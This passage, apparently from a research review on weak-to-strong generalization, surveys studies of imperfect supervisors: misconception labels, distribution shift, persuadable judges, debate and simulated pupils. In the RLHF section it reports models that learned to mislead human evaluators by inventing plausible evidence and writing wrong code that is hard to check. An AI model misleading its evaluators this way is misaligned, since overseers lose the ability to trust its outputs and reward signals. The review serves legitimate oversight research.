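The quality of the steps seems to explain this. A solution can reach a wrong answer through one slip in otherwise sound reasoning. He and colleagues reviewed 60 incorrect solutions from each of several models that had served as supervisors, and counted the steps that were illogical or irrelevant. These made up 11.7% of the steps in GPT-4o-mini's incorrect solutions and 40.0% in those from one version of Cohere's Command-R. About 90% of the final answers were wrong in both sets of training data, but the student trained on GPT-4o-mini's solutions scored 44.8%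 on MATH, while the one trained on Command-R's scored 32.8%.

The final answer is therefore a poor measure of how wrong a worked solution is. In terms of the earlier example, only 10% of these labels had the right answer, but most of their steps were right, and the student could learn from those steps.

The result may not carry over to human supervisors. GPT-4o-mini was probably better at math than the student, so this wasn't a weak-to-strong experiment, and its errors didn't follow a chosen rule. If a person's solutions to hard problems all rest on the same false assumption, most of the steps may be valid, but the solutions still teach that assumption. The misconceptions in MalAlgoLib are errors of this kind, and models learned them well.

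### Supervisors with unbalanced experience

A supervisor may also do badly on cases that are rare in its training data, such as the birds on unusual backgrounds in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*. In that paper, Liu, Dong and Lei work out how the student's gain depends on how often these minority cases appear in each dataset.

Let ℓ be the share of minority cases in the data that trained the supervisor, u their share in the data it labels for the student, and t their share in the test. The theory covers linear models whose error comes from having too few, noisy labels. When the student has plenty of data and represents backgrounds in a way unrelated to the supervisor's, the student's improvement in squared error is proportional to

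k + D[(t − ℓ)² − (u − ℓ)²]

Here k is the number of background features the supervisor uses, and D measures how far apart the two groups are in those features, relative to the variation within each group. The gain shrinks as the squared difference between u and ℓ grows.

Suppose k is 1, D is 20, and minority cases make up 40% of the supervisor's training data and half of the test set. If they also make up 40% of the student's data, the expression is 1 + 20 × 0.01 = 1.2, so the student beats its supervisor. If they make up only 10%, it is 1 + 20 × (0.01 − 0.09) = −0.6, and the student does worse than its supervisor, however many labels it gets. At that 10% share, the student does worse whenever D is more than 12.5 times k.

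This happens because this student can't represent how the supervisor's behaviour depends on background, so it learns the average of that behaviour over the backgrounds it sees. The supervisor's training made that average accurate for one mix of cases, and a different mix makes it less accurate. If the student's background features overlap with the supervisor's, the best value of u can move away from ℓ.

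Liu, Dong and Lei tested the idea on four sets of images:

- **Waterbirds**, where the type of bird usually goes with a particular background.
- **BFFHQ**, where age usually goes with gender.
- **ImageNet-9**, where the object usually goes with a particular background.
- **BG-COCO**, their own set of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors.

Balancing the students' data reduced their gain when the supervisor had trained on skewed data, but increased it when the supervisor had trained on balanced data. A developer who collects a balanced set of cases for labelling may therefore see a smaller gain if the supervisor has narrow experience.

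Their remedy adds a second round of training. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they keep only the items on which the student is most confident and retrain it on the supervisor's labels for those. They also use a loss that is more forgiving of labels the student finds implausible. If the student gives the supervisor's label a probability of p, the loss is

(1 − p^q)/q

where q is between 0 and 1. For a label to which the student gives a 1% chance, this is 1.8 when q is 0.5, compared with 4.6 for the usual loss. A few bad labels therefore pull less hard on the student.

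Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, model pair and type of imbalance. The average relative improvement ranged from 4.3% on BFFHQ to 11.7% on ImageNet-9. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose by a relative 21%. Both parts of the method helped, but using all the items instead of only the confident ones hurt accuracy more when the supervisor was skewed and the student's data were balanced.

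In that setting, the remedy works partly by filtering out minority cases, which brings the student's data closer to the supervisor's. This makes sense when the supervisor is unreliable on those cases and the student can handle them using what it learned elsewhere. The remedy would do little about a confident misconception, because a student that has learned a wrong rule may be most confident where the rule applies, and retraining would then keep the wrong labels. Methods that use correct labels to learn which supervision to trust don't have to rely on the student's confidence.

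### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

A radiologist who is used to one kind of scanner may misread images from another. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. They simulate the problem by training a supervisor on one kind of data and having it label another, so the supervisor's errors come from the change in data.

In the first experiment, AlexNet learned from ordinary ImageNet photographs and then labelled copies with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, frost and noise. The student was a stronger vision model. PGR was about 0.74 on uncorrupted images in one version of the experiment, but students did worse than their supervisors on 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption.

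This count averages two versions of the experiment, one with the published AlexNet and one in which Jeon and colleagues retrained its final layer. Students did worse than their supervisors on 6 kinds of corruption in the first version and 14 in the second. These losses were small, and the largest, for glass blur, was under two percentage points of accuracy. For most corruptions, the student was about as accurate as AlexNet, while the ceiling was often 20 to 35 points higher.

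For one kind of noise, AlexNet was right only about 4% of the time. If its errors were spread randomly over the 1,000 possible classes, students could still learn the right answers given enough images, because each wrong class would get only about 0.1% of the labels. The students' failure suggests that AlexNet's errors were systematic, that there were too few images to average them out, or both.

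More natural changes in the data also removed most of the gain. Jeon and colleagues tested animal photographs from new camera locations, tissue images from new hospitals and satellite images from a different period. Average PGR was 0.02, and on the satellite images the student scored slightly below its supervisor (25.7% against 26.2%).

Unfamiliar cases did less harm with text. PGR was 0.22 when a supervisor trained on judgments of helpfulness labelled comparisons about harmlessness, and 0.23 when the supervisor was trained on harmlessness. However, the students in the unfamiliar condition had three times as much training data, so the shift itself may have lowered PGR by more than 0.01.

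Jeon and colleagues' method, RAVEN, uses several supervisors and adjusts each one's weight while the student trains. It begins with the items on which all the supervisors agree. With three supervisors, it raised average PGR on the natural image sets to 0.16, compared with 0.10 with equal weights. In most of these tests, the supervisors differed only in their random starting points. People who trained at the same medical school may agree on a wrong diagnosis, and RAVEN would treat that case as easy.

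### Which of these errors people plausibly make

Error that rises with human-rated difficulty is the most realistic of these patterns. Hase and colleagues cite estimates that experts get about 90% right on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and at most 72% on difficult graduate-level science questions. An experimenter would also need to know how often experts who miss a question choose the same wrong option. Exam records could show this, and on some questions experts probably do so often. The teachers who wrote the Eedi questions, for example, based many of the wrong options on particular misconceptions.

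Uneven experience is also realistic, since no doctor or lawyer sees every kind of case equally often. But in Liu, Dong and Lei's theory, the supervisor's errors come from examples that are too few and too noisy. People with little experience of a kind of case often apply a rule that works elsewhere, so their errors are more regular than the theory assumes.

Corrupted photographs are useful mainly because they let experimenters easily create many kinds of unfamiliar data. However, a person can usually recognize a dog in a grainy picture, while AlexNet often can't. Difficulty scores based on the smallest model that succeeds are also convenient, as is the sudden drop from 95% to 40% in the worked example, but a person's accuracy would decline more gradually than that.

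All the supervisors in these experiments had to label every item. People can decline to label a case that is too hard for them, which would remove many of the errors they make by guessing. Declining would prevent far fewer of the errors caused by tempting wrong answers, because someone who falls for one usually doesn't notice that the question was hard.

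## Judges and raters swayed by persuasion and presentation

In most of the experiments so far, the supervisor's mistake depended on the question. A supervisor who multiplies only the first term in a bracket gets 2(x + 4) = 12 wrong whatever the student does. But a persuadable judge's mistake depends on how the student answers. The same wrong solution might fail as a single line but pass with a confident explanation. Because the student writes the explanation, training the student can change how often the judge is wrong.

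### How training can make a judge less accurate

Suppose a model answers questions and argues for its answers, and a judge who can't fully check them decides which to approve. Reinforcement learning then runs in a loop:

1. The model writes several answers to a question, each with an argument.
2. The judge approves the answers that seem right, including some that are wrong but well argued.
3. Each approval earns a reward, and training makes similar answers more likely.
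4. The model's next answers are more convincing, whether or not more of them are correct. The judge approves more of the wrong ones, and the loop starts again.

Let c be the share of answers that are correct, a the probability that the judge approves a correct answer, and f the probability that it approves a wrong one. Then

approval rate = ca + (1 − c)f

Suppose half the answers are correct, and the judge approves 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 60%. If better arguments lead the judge to approve 65% of the wrong ones, the overall rate rises to 72.5%, although no more answers are correct. To reach 72.5% through correctness alone, the model would have to get about 81% of its answers right instead of 50%. For a model near the limit of its ability, improving its arguments is probably easier than getting that many more answers right.

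Persuasion also weakens the incentive to answer correctly. Replacing a wrong answer with a correct one raises the chance of approval by a − f, which is 40 percentage points at first but 15 once f has risen. If f reaches a, the reward no longer depends on correctness.

PGR is misleading here because it treats the supervisor's score as fixed. In the example, the judge's accuracy falls from about 70% to about 57.5%. If the questions have two options, so that judging an answer amounts to choosing one, and the ceiling is 90%, the student's PGR rises from −1 to −0.23 even though the student is still right half the time. Researchers who use a persuadable judge therefore need to report the judge's accuracy before and after training, along with the student's.

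Egashira and colleagues' verifier, which accepted any answer containing "Certainly", was a very simple judge of this kind. The experimenters chose the one trick that worked on it. Many tricks work on people, and nobody has a full list, so a model trained on human approval may find some that its developers don't know about.

### Human evaluators before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained seven-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between the right answer to a question and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote Python programs to solve competition problems.

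Human verdicts are too slow to collect during training, so the team used automatic stand-ins. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this rule after a pilot in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's verdicts had a 0.59 correlation with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts.

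The programming reward was therefore an engineered supervisor with a known weakness. The reading rewards had whatever weaknesses were in the human data.

After training, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer to the reading questions, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

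| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. With the first reading reward, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random, partly because the scoring counted "not sure" as disagreement with the model.

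Carelessness doesn't explain the increase in errors. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, so the result doesn't come from a few gullible people.

The models had learned several ways to pass evaluation. The reading model made up evidence even before training, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and after training it included plausible statistics. The trained model also stopped making arguments that began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, the programming model's wrong programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests, and some of these programs passed every test the evaluators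 wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests and still fooled the evaluator. The earlier model's program passed 58.3%, but its clear structure made the error easy to find.

Wen and colleagues repeated the training with the true reward, which depended on choosing the correct answer or passing every test. Correctness improved, while human approval rose only slightly or fell. Approval of wrong answers rose much less than it had under the flawed rewards. So reinforcement learning doesn't have to make a model as misleading as it did with those rewards.

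The comparison is cleaner for programming than for reading, where the two rewards differed both in accuracy and in whether arguments affected them. Both programming rewards came from running tests, one using two tests and the other using all of them, and evaluators became better calibrated when the model trained on all of them. In the reading task, the true reward depended only on the chosen option, so the model trained on it gained nothing by arguing well. Its explanations were generally unconvincing, and many evaluators said they were unsure.

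These models were not more capable than their evaluators, who were weak supervisors mainly because they had so little time. More time might have helped them. On the other hand, nobody told the models to mislead anyone, and two of the three rewards were a kind developers commonly use.

A probing method also did little better than chance at detecting the wrong programs, though it had been almost perfect (an AUC of 0.993) at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. Probes had worked well on the quirky models of Mallen and colleagues, but those models had also learned to give correct answers. A possible explanation is that a small model that writes a wrong program for a hard problem does not represent the program as wrong.

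### Judges who start with different beliefs

A judge's existing beliefs may affect which arguments persuade them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with skeptical views to judge whether claims were true, such as a claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Expert fact-checkers had already established the correct answers from scientific articles.

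Each participant gave a first verdict, read three rounds of argument from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then gave a final verdict. In 448 sessions, two copies of the model debated the claim. In another 448, a single copy argued for a side that the researchers had picked at random, an arrangement known as consultancy.

When the lone adviser argued for the wrong side, judges' accuracy fell from 61% to 37%. It fell from 64% to 29% for people with mainstream views and from 58% to 47% for skeptics. These figures combine the results that Rahman and colleagues give separately for judges who at first agreed and disagreed with the adviser. The same calculation shows how many judges sided with the adviser before and after hearing the arguments:

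| Judges | Agreed with an adviser on the true side | Agreed with an adviser on the false side |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mainstream views | 63% → 86% | 36% → 71% |
| Skeptical views | 61% → 82% | 42% → 53% |
| All | 62% → 84% | 39% → 63% |

Overall, the adviser persuaded about as many judges when it was wrong as when it was right. In terms of the loop, its arguments raised a and f by similar amounts, so judges approved much more often but were no better at telling truth from falsehood.

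Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, with gains of about seven points among both people with mainstream views and skeptics. It fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy, which uses a lone adviser. Final accuracy was higher with debate than with consultancy, by 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for skeptics.

These results don't show that people with mainstream views are easier to fool. Both the 4.7-point advantage among skeptics and the difference between the groups (p = 0.13) could be due to chance. General views about the pandemic are also a poor guide to whether someone knows how well a cloth mask filters aerosols, and the two groups started out almost equally accurate.

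Rahman and colleagues then tried to build artificial versions of these judges. They gave GPT-4o each participant's age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs and had it judge the same sessions. With a lone adviser, these personas raised agreement with the human verdicts from 52.2% to 64.7% (chance is 50%). With debate, the personas made no real difference (67.9% without a persona and 66.1% with one).

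The AI judges with personas were also more accurate than the people they imitated. After debates, they were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time. Rahman and colleagues see this as promising for AI supervision. But it is a problem for an experimenter who wants a supervisor with human weaknesses, because these judges disagreed with their human counterparts about a third of the time and made fewer mistakes. A student trained on their verdicts would therefore face a different and probably milder bias.

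Nobody trained a model on these verdicts. GPT-4o argued as well as it could without practice against these judges, so the results cover only one round of argument and judgment.

### Weak AI judges and stronger debaters

Language models can also serve as persuadable judges without being given a persona. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired five judges with more capable models and measured how often each judge approved wrong answers or rejected right ones. The judges' errors arose naturally; the experimenters changed only what the judges read. Three pairs worked on programming problems and two on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids.

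In the simplest format, the judge saw only the stronger model's answer. In consultancy, it also read that model's defence of the answer. In debate, a second copy of the stronger model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. Unlike the advisers in the COVID-19 study, these models argued for answers they had chosen themselves.

Each pair of figures in the last three columns gives false approvals first and false rejections second, as percentages of all verdicts.

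| Stronger model and judge | Problems each solves alone | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 62.5%, 12.5% | 13.3 / 10.8 | 18.3 / 0.8 | 8.3 / 0.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 60.5%, 28.8% | 16.0 / 21.0 | 27.7 / 2.5 | 18.5 / 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7%, 65.2% | 17.0 / 4.7 | 16.0 / 3.5 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7%, 59.0% | 13.0 / 3.7 | 13.5 / 4.6 | 13.5 / 3.4 |
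| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2%, 52.0% | 11.3 / 13.8 | 13.3 / 10.3 | 14.9 / 7.5 |

The results for the two Opus models show why overall accuracy can be a poor guide to a judge's value in training. When the judge read a defence, its total errors fell from 37.0% to 30.3% because it rejected far fewer correct answers, but it also approved more wrong ones.

Opus 4.6 got about 39.5% of the puzzles wrong, which makes it possible to estimate a and f. When the judge saw only the answer, it approved about 65% of correct answers and 41% of wrong ones. After a defence, it approved 96% and 70%. The gap was about 25 points in both cases, so although the judge was more accurate after a defence, it gave almost no extra incentive to be right. After a debate, it approved 99% of correct answers and 47% of wrong ones, a gap of about 52 points.

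Debate reduced false approvals for three of the five judges. For the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those judges also did less checking of their own when a critic was present. When gpt-oss-20B reached the right verdict, it had done its own checking 82% of the time with consultancy and 31% with debate. Another language model classified this behaviour and no person checked its classifications, but the fall is large.

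In one debate, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when the input was 0. The judge still approved the program with 99% confidence, citing a special rule for that input that the program didn't contain.

The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to how well a judge handles correct and incorrect answers. With Qwen3.5-35B as the judge, debate's advantage over consultancy was 0.14 under the original instructions, which told the judge, among other things, to treat a model's defence of its own work as biased. Under simpler instructions the advantage was 0.07, because the judge's verdicts improved in consultancy and barely changed in debate.

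The lower rate of false approvals is encouraging, but the study did not train a student on the verdicts, so the stronger models had no chance to learn which arguments get past a judge and a critic together.

### Simulated bias in preference labels

Developers usually collect preference labels before training a reward model on them. Experimenters can simulate a biased rater by changing these labels, which lets them choose the bias and how much of it to add. Because the errors are set in advance, they don't grow as the student improves.

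Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, tested three such biases. They had a language model score 2,000 answers while playing 14 characters, such as a child, a professor and a chief executive. Ten other AI judges scored the same answers for qualities such as truthfulness and clarity. They then trained a small model, called an aggregator, to predict the characters' scores from the judges' scores.

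The researchers replaced some characters in the training data with biased versions. One kind rated everything up to 2 points too high or too low on a ten-point scale. Another added random errors of up to 3 points in either direction. The third avoided extreme scores by compressing the scale into the range 2 to 8.

With clean data, the best aggregator explained about 58% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.578). R² stayed above 0.50 when 30% of the data had random errors. It fell below 0.40 when one of the other biases affected half the data, and compressing the scale lowered it the most.

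This fits the pattern of random errors averaging out, but the result for squeezed scales may look worse than it is. R² falls because the numbers are off, but a rater who records 9 as 7.4 and 8 as 6.8 still puts the two answers in the right order. None of the three biases depends on how an answer argues its case, so a student would have little to exploit. For example, a rater who adds two points to every score doesn't give any answer an advantage.

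#### Choice blindness

Raters may fail to notice when someone changes their judgments. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare pairs of chatbot answers and explain some of their choices. Four times per person, the page asking for an explanation showed the answer they had rejected and labeled it as their choice. Participants failed to object in 91% of the 200 cases. Some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer.

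Psychologists call this choice blindness. It suggests that asking raters to explain their choices is a weak check on the labels, since people can give a reasonable-sounding explanation for a choice they didn't make. It doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because each person's original choice was genuine and the experimenter switched it afterwards.

Wu also tested 15 language models as judges. When the experimenter calmly and falsely told a model that it had preferred the other answer, nine models almost always corrected the mistake, and the other six accepted the false claim between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. But when the experimenter correctly stated the model's choice, called the other answer much better and suggested that the model reconsider, the median model of the 13 tested this way gave in 91.4% of the time. Such direct pressure is stronger persuasion than most answers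 contain, but it requires no argument.

Wu ran a separate experiment to see how artificial label errors affect training. Wu took an existing set of about 160,000 human preferences and swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu then trained two reward models on the results, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion.

The average difference in score between preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the smaller model's labels were wrong, and when 33% of the larger model's were. But accuracy at picking the preferred answer barely changed at first. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, was still above 61% with 30% swapped, and reached chance with 50% swapped.

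Wu regards this as a hidden failure because developers who look only at accuracy would miss the damage. However, we would expect random errors to cause part of this damage too, since they make a well-fitted model less confident without necessarily changing which answer it scores higher.

A test closer to actual use did find harm. For each of 200 prompts, another model wrote 64 answers, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. A reward model trained on unaltered labels then scored the picks. The benefit of choosing among many answers shrank as the share of swapped labels rose. It disappeared at 50%, as expected, because the labels then contain no information about which answer is better. More worryingly, the altered reward models still gave their own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would think the selection was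 working.

As the labels got worse, the smaller reward model also relied more on presentation. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. Training a student against that reward model would do more to encourage long answers, even though the swaps were unrelated to length.

The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Wu swapped either the 30% of labels where the two answers' scores were closest or the 30% where they were furthest apart. Errors on the close calls nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, while errors on the clear cases left most of it intact. The smaller model disagreed with the version trained on clean labels on 40% of test pairs when the errors were on close calls, and on 23% when they were on clear cases.

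Wu argues that a reward model learns much of what it learns from close calls, and that judges are easiest to sway in those cases. The evidence for the second claim comes from the language models, which were more likely to accept a false account of their choice when their preference was weak. The human experiment didn't establish the same pattern, so it is plausible, but not shown, that the targeted swaps resemble human error.

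#### Raters who usually prefer the biased answer

Randomly swapping labels can't show what happens when raters consistently prefer a tempting mistake. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, built labels with this consistent error from questions designed to trigger known reasoning biases. One classic question describes a politically active woman called Linda and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second, although it can't be more likely than the first.

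For each question, Horter and colleagues paired the correct answer with one that reflects the bias. They then labelled the biased answer as preferred as often as the correct one, three times as often, or five times as often. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a seven-billion-parameter language model.

Standard reward modelling describes a rater who chooses between answers A and B with the formula

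P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards the rater would give on reflection, and β is the rater's assumed rationality. If A's reward is 1 unit higher, a rater with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time, while one with β = 0.1 picks it about 52% of the time. Developers normally use the same β for every label.

Horter and colleagues instead lowered β for labels that looked biased. Another language model estimated the probability D that the rater's choice reflected a bias, and they set

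β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the point at which β falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls. Suppose θ is 0.5 and k is 10. A choice with D = 0.8 gets a β of about 0.05, and one with D = 0.2 gets about 0.95. At the start of training, a label's pull on the reward model is proportional to β, so three biased labels would have a combined pull of about 0.14 against 0.95 for a single unbiased one.

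The results below come from 2,900 test questions covering 29 biases. Before any of this training, the language model got 42.4% right. The study did not measure a ceiling, so the PGR figures assume a ceiling of 100% and treat the share of correct labels as the supervisor's score.

| Biased labels per correct label | Share of labels that are correct | Accuracy with fixed β (PGR) | Accuracy with adjusted β (PGR) |
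|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% | 47.9% (−0.04) | 82.7% (0.65) |
| 3 | 25% | 1.8% (−0.31) | 67.6% (0.57) |
| 5 | 17% | 1.8% (−0.18) | 53.5% (0.44) |

With a fixed β, the student behaved almost exactly as the argument about the most common label predicts. It was right about half the time when the labels were evenly split, and almost never right once biased labels were in the majority. It could answer 42.4% of the questions correctly before training, but this did almost nothing to stop it from learning the biased labels. PGR is slightly higher with five biased labels than with three only because the supervisor's score is lower.

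Horter and colleagues also tried fixed values of β from 0.1 to 1 with three biased labels for every correct one, but none helped. A single value changes how reliable the model assumes every rater is, but it doesn't change which answer has more labels.

Adjusting β improved results because the language model used to detect bias supplied outside information. After the researchers corrected the model using 20 labelled examples per bias, it identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of pairs. For the 21 biases it recognized more than 85% of the time, the student's accuracy was over 80 points higher than with a fixed β. For the four it recognized less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point.

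The bias detector's task was also easier than it would be in the persuasion loop, because it scored labels for a fixed set of answers written before the student began training. If the student's own answers went to the raters and the detector during training, the student could learn to write arguments that mislead both.

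## Whether the injected errors resemble human errors

Many of the supervisors described so far make mistakes that an experimenter thought people might make. Some of these guesses have support. Multiplying only the first term in a bracket, for instance, is an error from published studies of pupils' algebra. Others, such as mislabelling every item with a long prompt, have very little. An experimenter who calls an engineered error human-like could mean any of four things:

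- **Error rate:** the simulator gets the same share of items wrong as people do.
- **Items:** it goes wrong on the same items.
- **Wrong answers:** it gives the same wrong answers to those items.
- **Response:** it reacts to correction and argument as people do.

The invented answers below show how these can differ. The pupil multiplies only the first term in a bracket, and three simulators try to imitate her. The last row repeats the first equation after a teacher has said "check your subtraction", although her mistake isn't in subtraction. Wrong answers are in bold.

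| Equation | Correct | Pupil | Simulator A | Simulator B | Simulator C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2(x + 4) = 12 | 2 | **4** | 2 | **1** | **4** |
| 3(x + 3) = 18 | 3 | **5** | 3 | **7** | **5** |
| x + 7 = 10 | 3 | 3 | **17** | 3 | 3 |
| 5x = 20 | 4 | 4 | **15** | 4 | 4 |
| 4x − 3 = 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2(x + 4) = 12, after the hint | 2 | **4** | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All three simulators match the pupil's 40% error rate on the five equations, but A matches nothing else. B also makes errors on the same equations as the pupil, but its wrong answers are different. C gives exactly the pupil's answers until the teacher speaks, and then solves the equation correctly.

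C is a poor substitute for the pupil only in experiments where someone challenges the supervisor, as a critic does in a debate. If the supervisor labels each item once and nobody replies, C is as good as the pupil, and a strong student could learn the pupil's rule from C's labels.

A matching error rate is weak evidence that injected errors resemble human errors, because an experimenter can produce one by replacing, for instance, 40% of any model's answers at random. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) similarly warns that superficially degraded output doesn't show that a simulation of students is faithful. Still, matching the human error rate by prompting can be hard. The AI judges with COVID-19 personas, for example, were more accurate than the people they imitated.

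### Right about difficulty, wrong about the mistake

Simulated pupils predict fairly well which questions real pupils find hard. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, had ten open language models play pupils at four skill levels and answer 631 multiple-choice questions from a US national mathematics assessment. For each question, they compared the shares of simulated and real pupils who answered correctly. With three of the best models combined, the correlation was 0.75 for grade 4, 0.76 for grade 8 and 0.82 for grade 12. Correlation doesn't measure whether the overall level matches, so simulated pupils could produce these results and still answer far more questions correctly than real pupils do.

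The simulated pupils were far less realistic in which wrong answers they chose. Their most common wrong answer matched that of real pupils on only about 31% to 47% of questions, depending on the model. Acquaye and colleagues compare this with a chance rate of 25% for questions with four options. But those questions have only three wrong options, so picking a wrong option at random would produce a match about a third of the time, and some of the models may have done no better.

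Models that were good at mathematics often simulated pupils poorly. Llama-3.3-70B could answer 92% of the questions itself but produced relatively poor correlations. Gemma-2-9B could answer only 72%, and its correlations ranged from 0.61 to 0.74. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call this the competence paradox in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*. A model can't forget the methods it has learned, so expert knowledge shapes its answers even when it plays a novice.

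Yuan and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid simulated student. It should apply its misconception consistently to relevant problems. Its mistakes and explanations should follow from that misconception across similar problems and throughout a conversation. On everything else, it should perform at the level of the learner it represents. Liu and colleagues' misconception-trained models failed the third requirement until their training data included some correct examples.

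Predicting the mistake a particular person will make is harder still. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models part of a real online mathematics tutoring chat and had them write the pupil's next message. When the tutor had asked a question, the simulated and real replies were both right or both wrong about 56% to 60% of the time. When the real pupil made an error, the simulated pupil made the same error only 1% to 8% of the time. Giving the models a summary of the whole conversation, which could reveal the pupil's errors, raised this to 19%.

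The figures are low partly because simulators sometimes answered correctly when the pupil didn't, as prompted models often did. Predicting which mistake a particular pupil will make next is also a stricter standard than a weak supervisor usually needs to meet, since an experimenter wants it to make the mistakes that people tend to make.

A fairer measure is how often both sides gave the same wrong answer on the items they both got wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to compare language models with one another. On HELM, a collection of benchmarks, a typical pair of models from different companies agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong. Comparing a simulated supervisor with a group of people in the same way would show how far its wrong answers resemble human ones and how far they are typical of language models.

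*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) provides the nearest comparison with human errors. It found a moderate correlation between the probability a model gives each wrong option and the share of students who choose it. Smaller models made more mistakes than larger ones but matched the students' choices about equally well, so making a supervisor weaker doesn't necessarily make its errors more like human errors.

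People are inconsistent in their own reasoning, so a simulator should not be expected to match them perfectly. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), participants saw the same everyday reasoning problems twice, and their accuracy on the two occasions correlated at 0.60. Changing a single word in a problem could also raise or lower accuracy. A program that applies one wrong rule every time is more consistent than people are, so its errors may be easier for a student model to learn.

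### Simulated pupils who give up a misconception too easily

*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* measures the response to correction, which it calls misconception faithfulness. A language model receives a mathematics problem and a pupil's wrong answer, and plays that pupil. A second model then gives one of three kinds of feedback:

- **Targeted** feedback addresses the misconception behind the answer.
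- **Misaligned** feedback addresses a different misconception from the same area of mathematics.
- **Generic** feedback says only that the answer is wrong.

Take a pupil who adds the tops and bottoms of fractions separately and gets 2/6 for 1/2 + 1/4. Advice to find a common denominator is targeted, while advice about multiplying fractions is misaligned. The study assumes that a faithful simulator should change to the correct answer mainly after targeted feedback. Its Selective Flip Score (SFS) is

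SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

where F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of cases in which the simulated pupil switches to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. If these shares are 80%, 20% and 20%, SFS is 0.6. If the kind of feedback makes no difference, SFS is 0.

The experiment covered seven models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, two sets of problems and two styles of prompt. SFS was never above 0.14. These are four of the models' results on arithmetic problems with the simpler prompt:

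| Model | Switched after targeted feedback | After misaligned feedback | After generic feedback | SFS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

The models seem to have responded to any correction by solving the problem themselves. In one case, a model that had received the misaligned feedback justified its new answer with a fact about absolute values that appeared only in the targeted feedback.

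The prompt gave the models the pupil's wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so perhaps they never worked out what the pupil believed. A follow-up makes this less likely for the stronger models. When asked to explain the wrong answer before getting any feedback, several of them wrote coherent explanations that fitted the misconception. They still abandoned the misconception after getting feedback, whatever the feedback was about.

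The study also reports that more capable models had lower SFS. Some of that relationship is built into the measure, because the study used F_G to represent capability and the SFS formula subtracts F_G.

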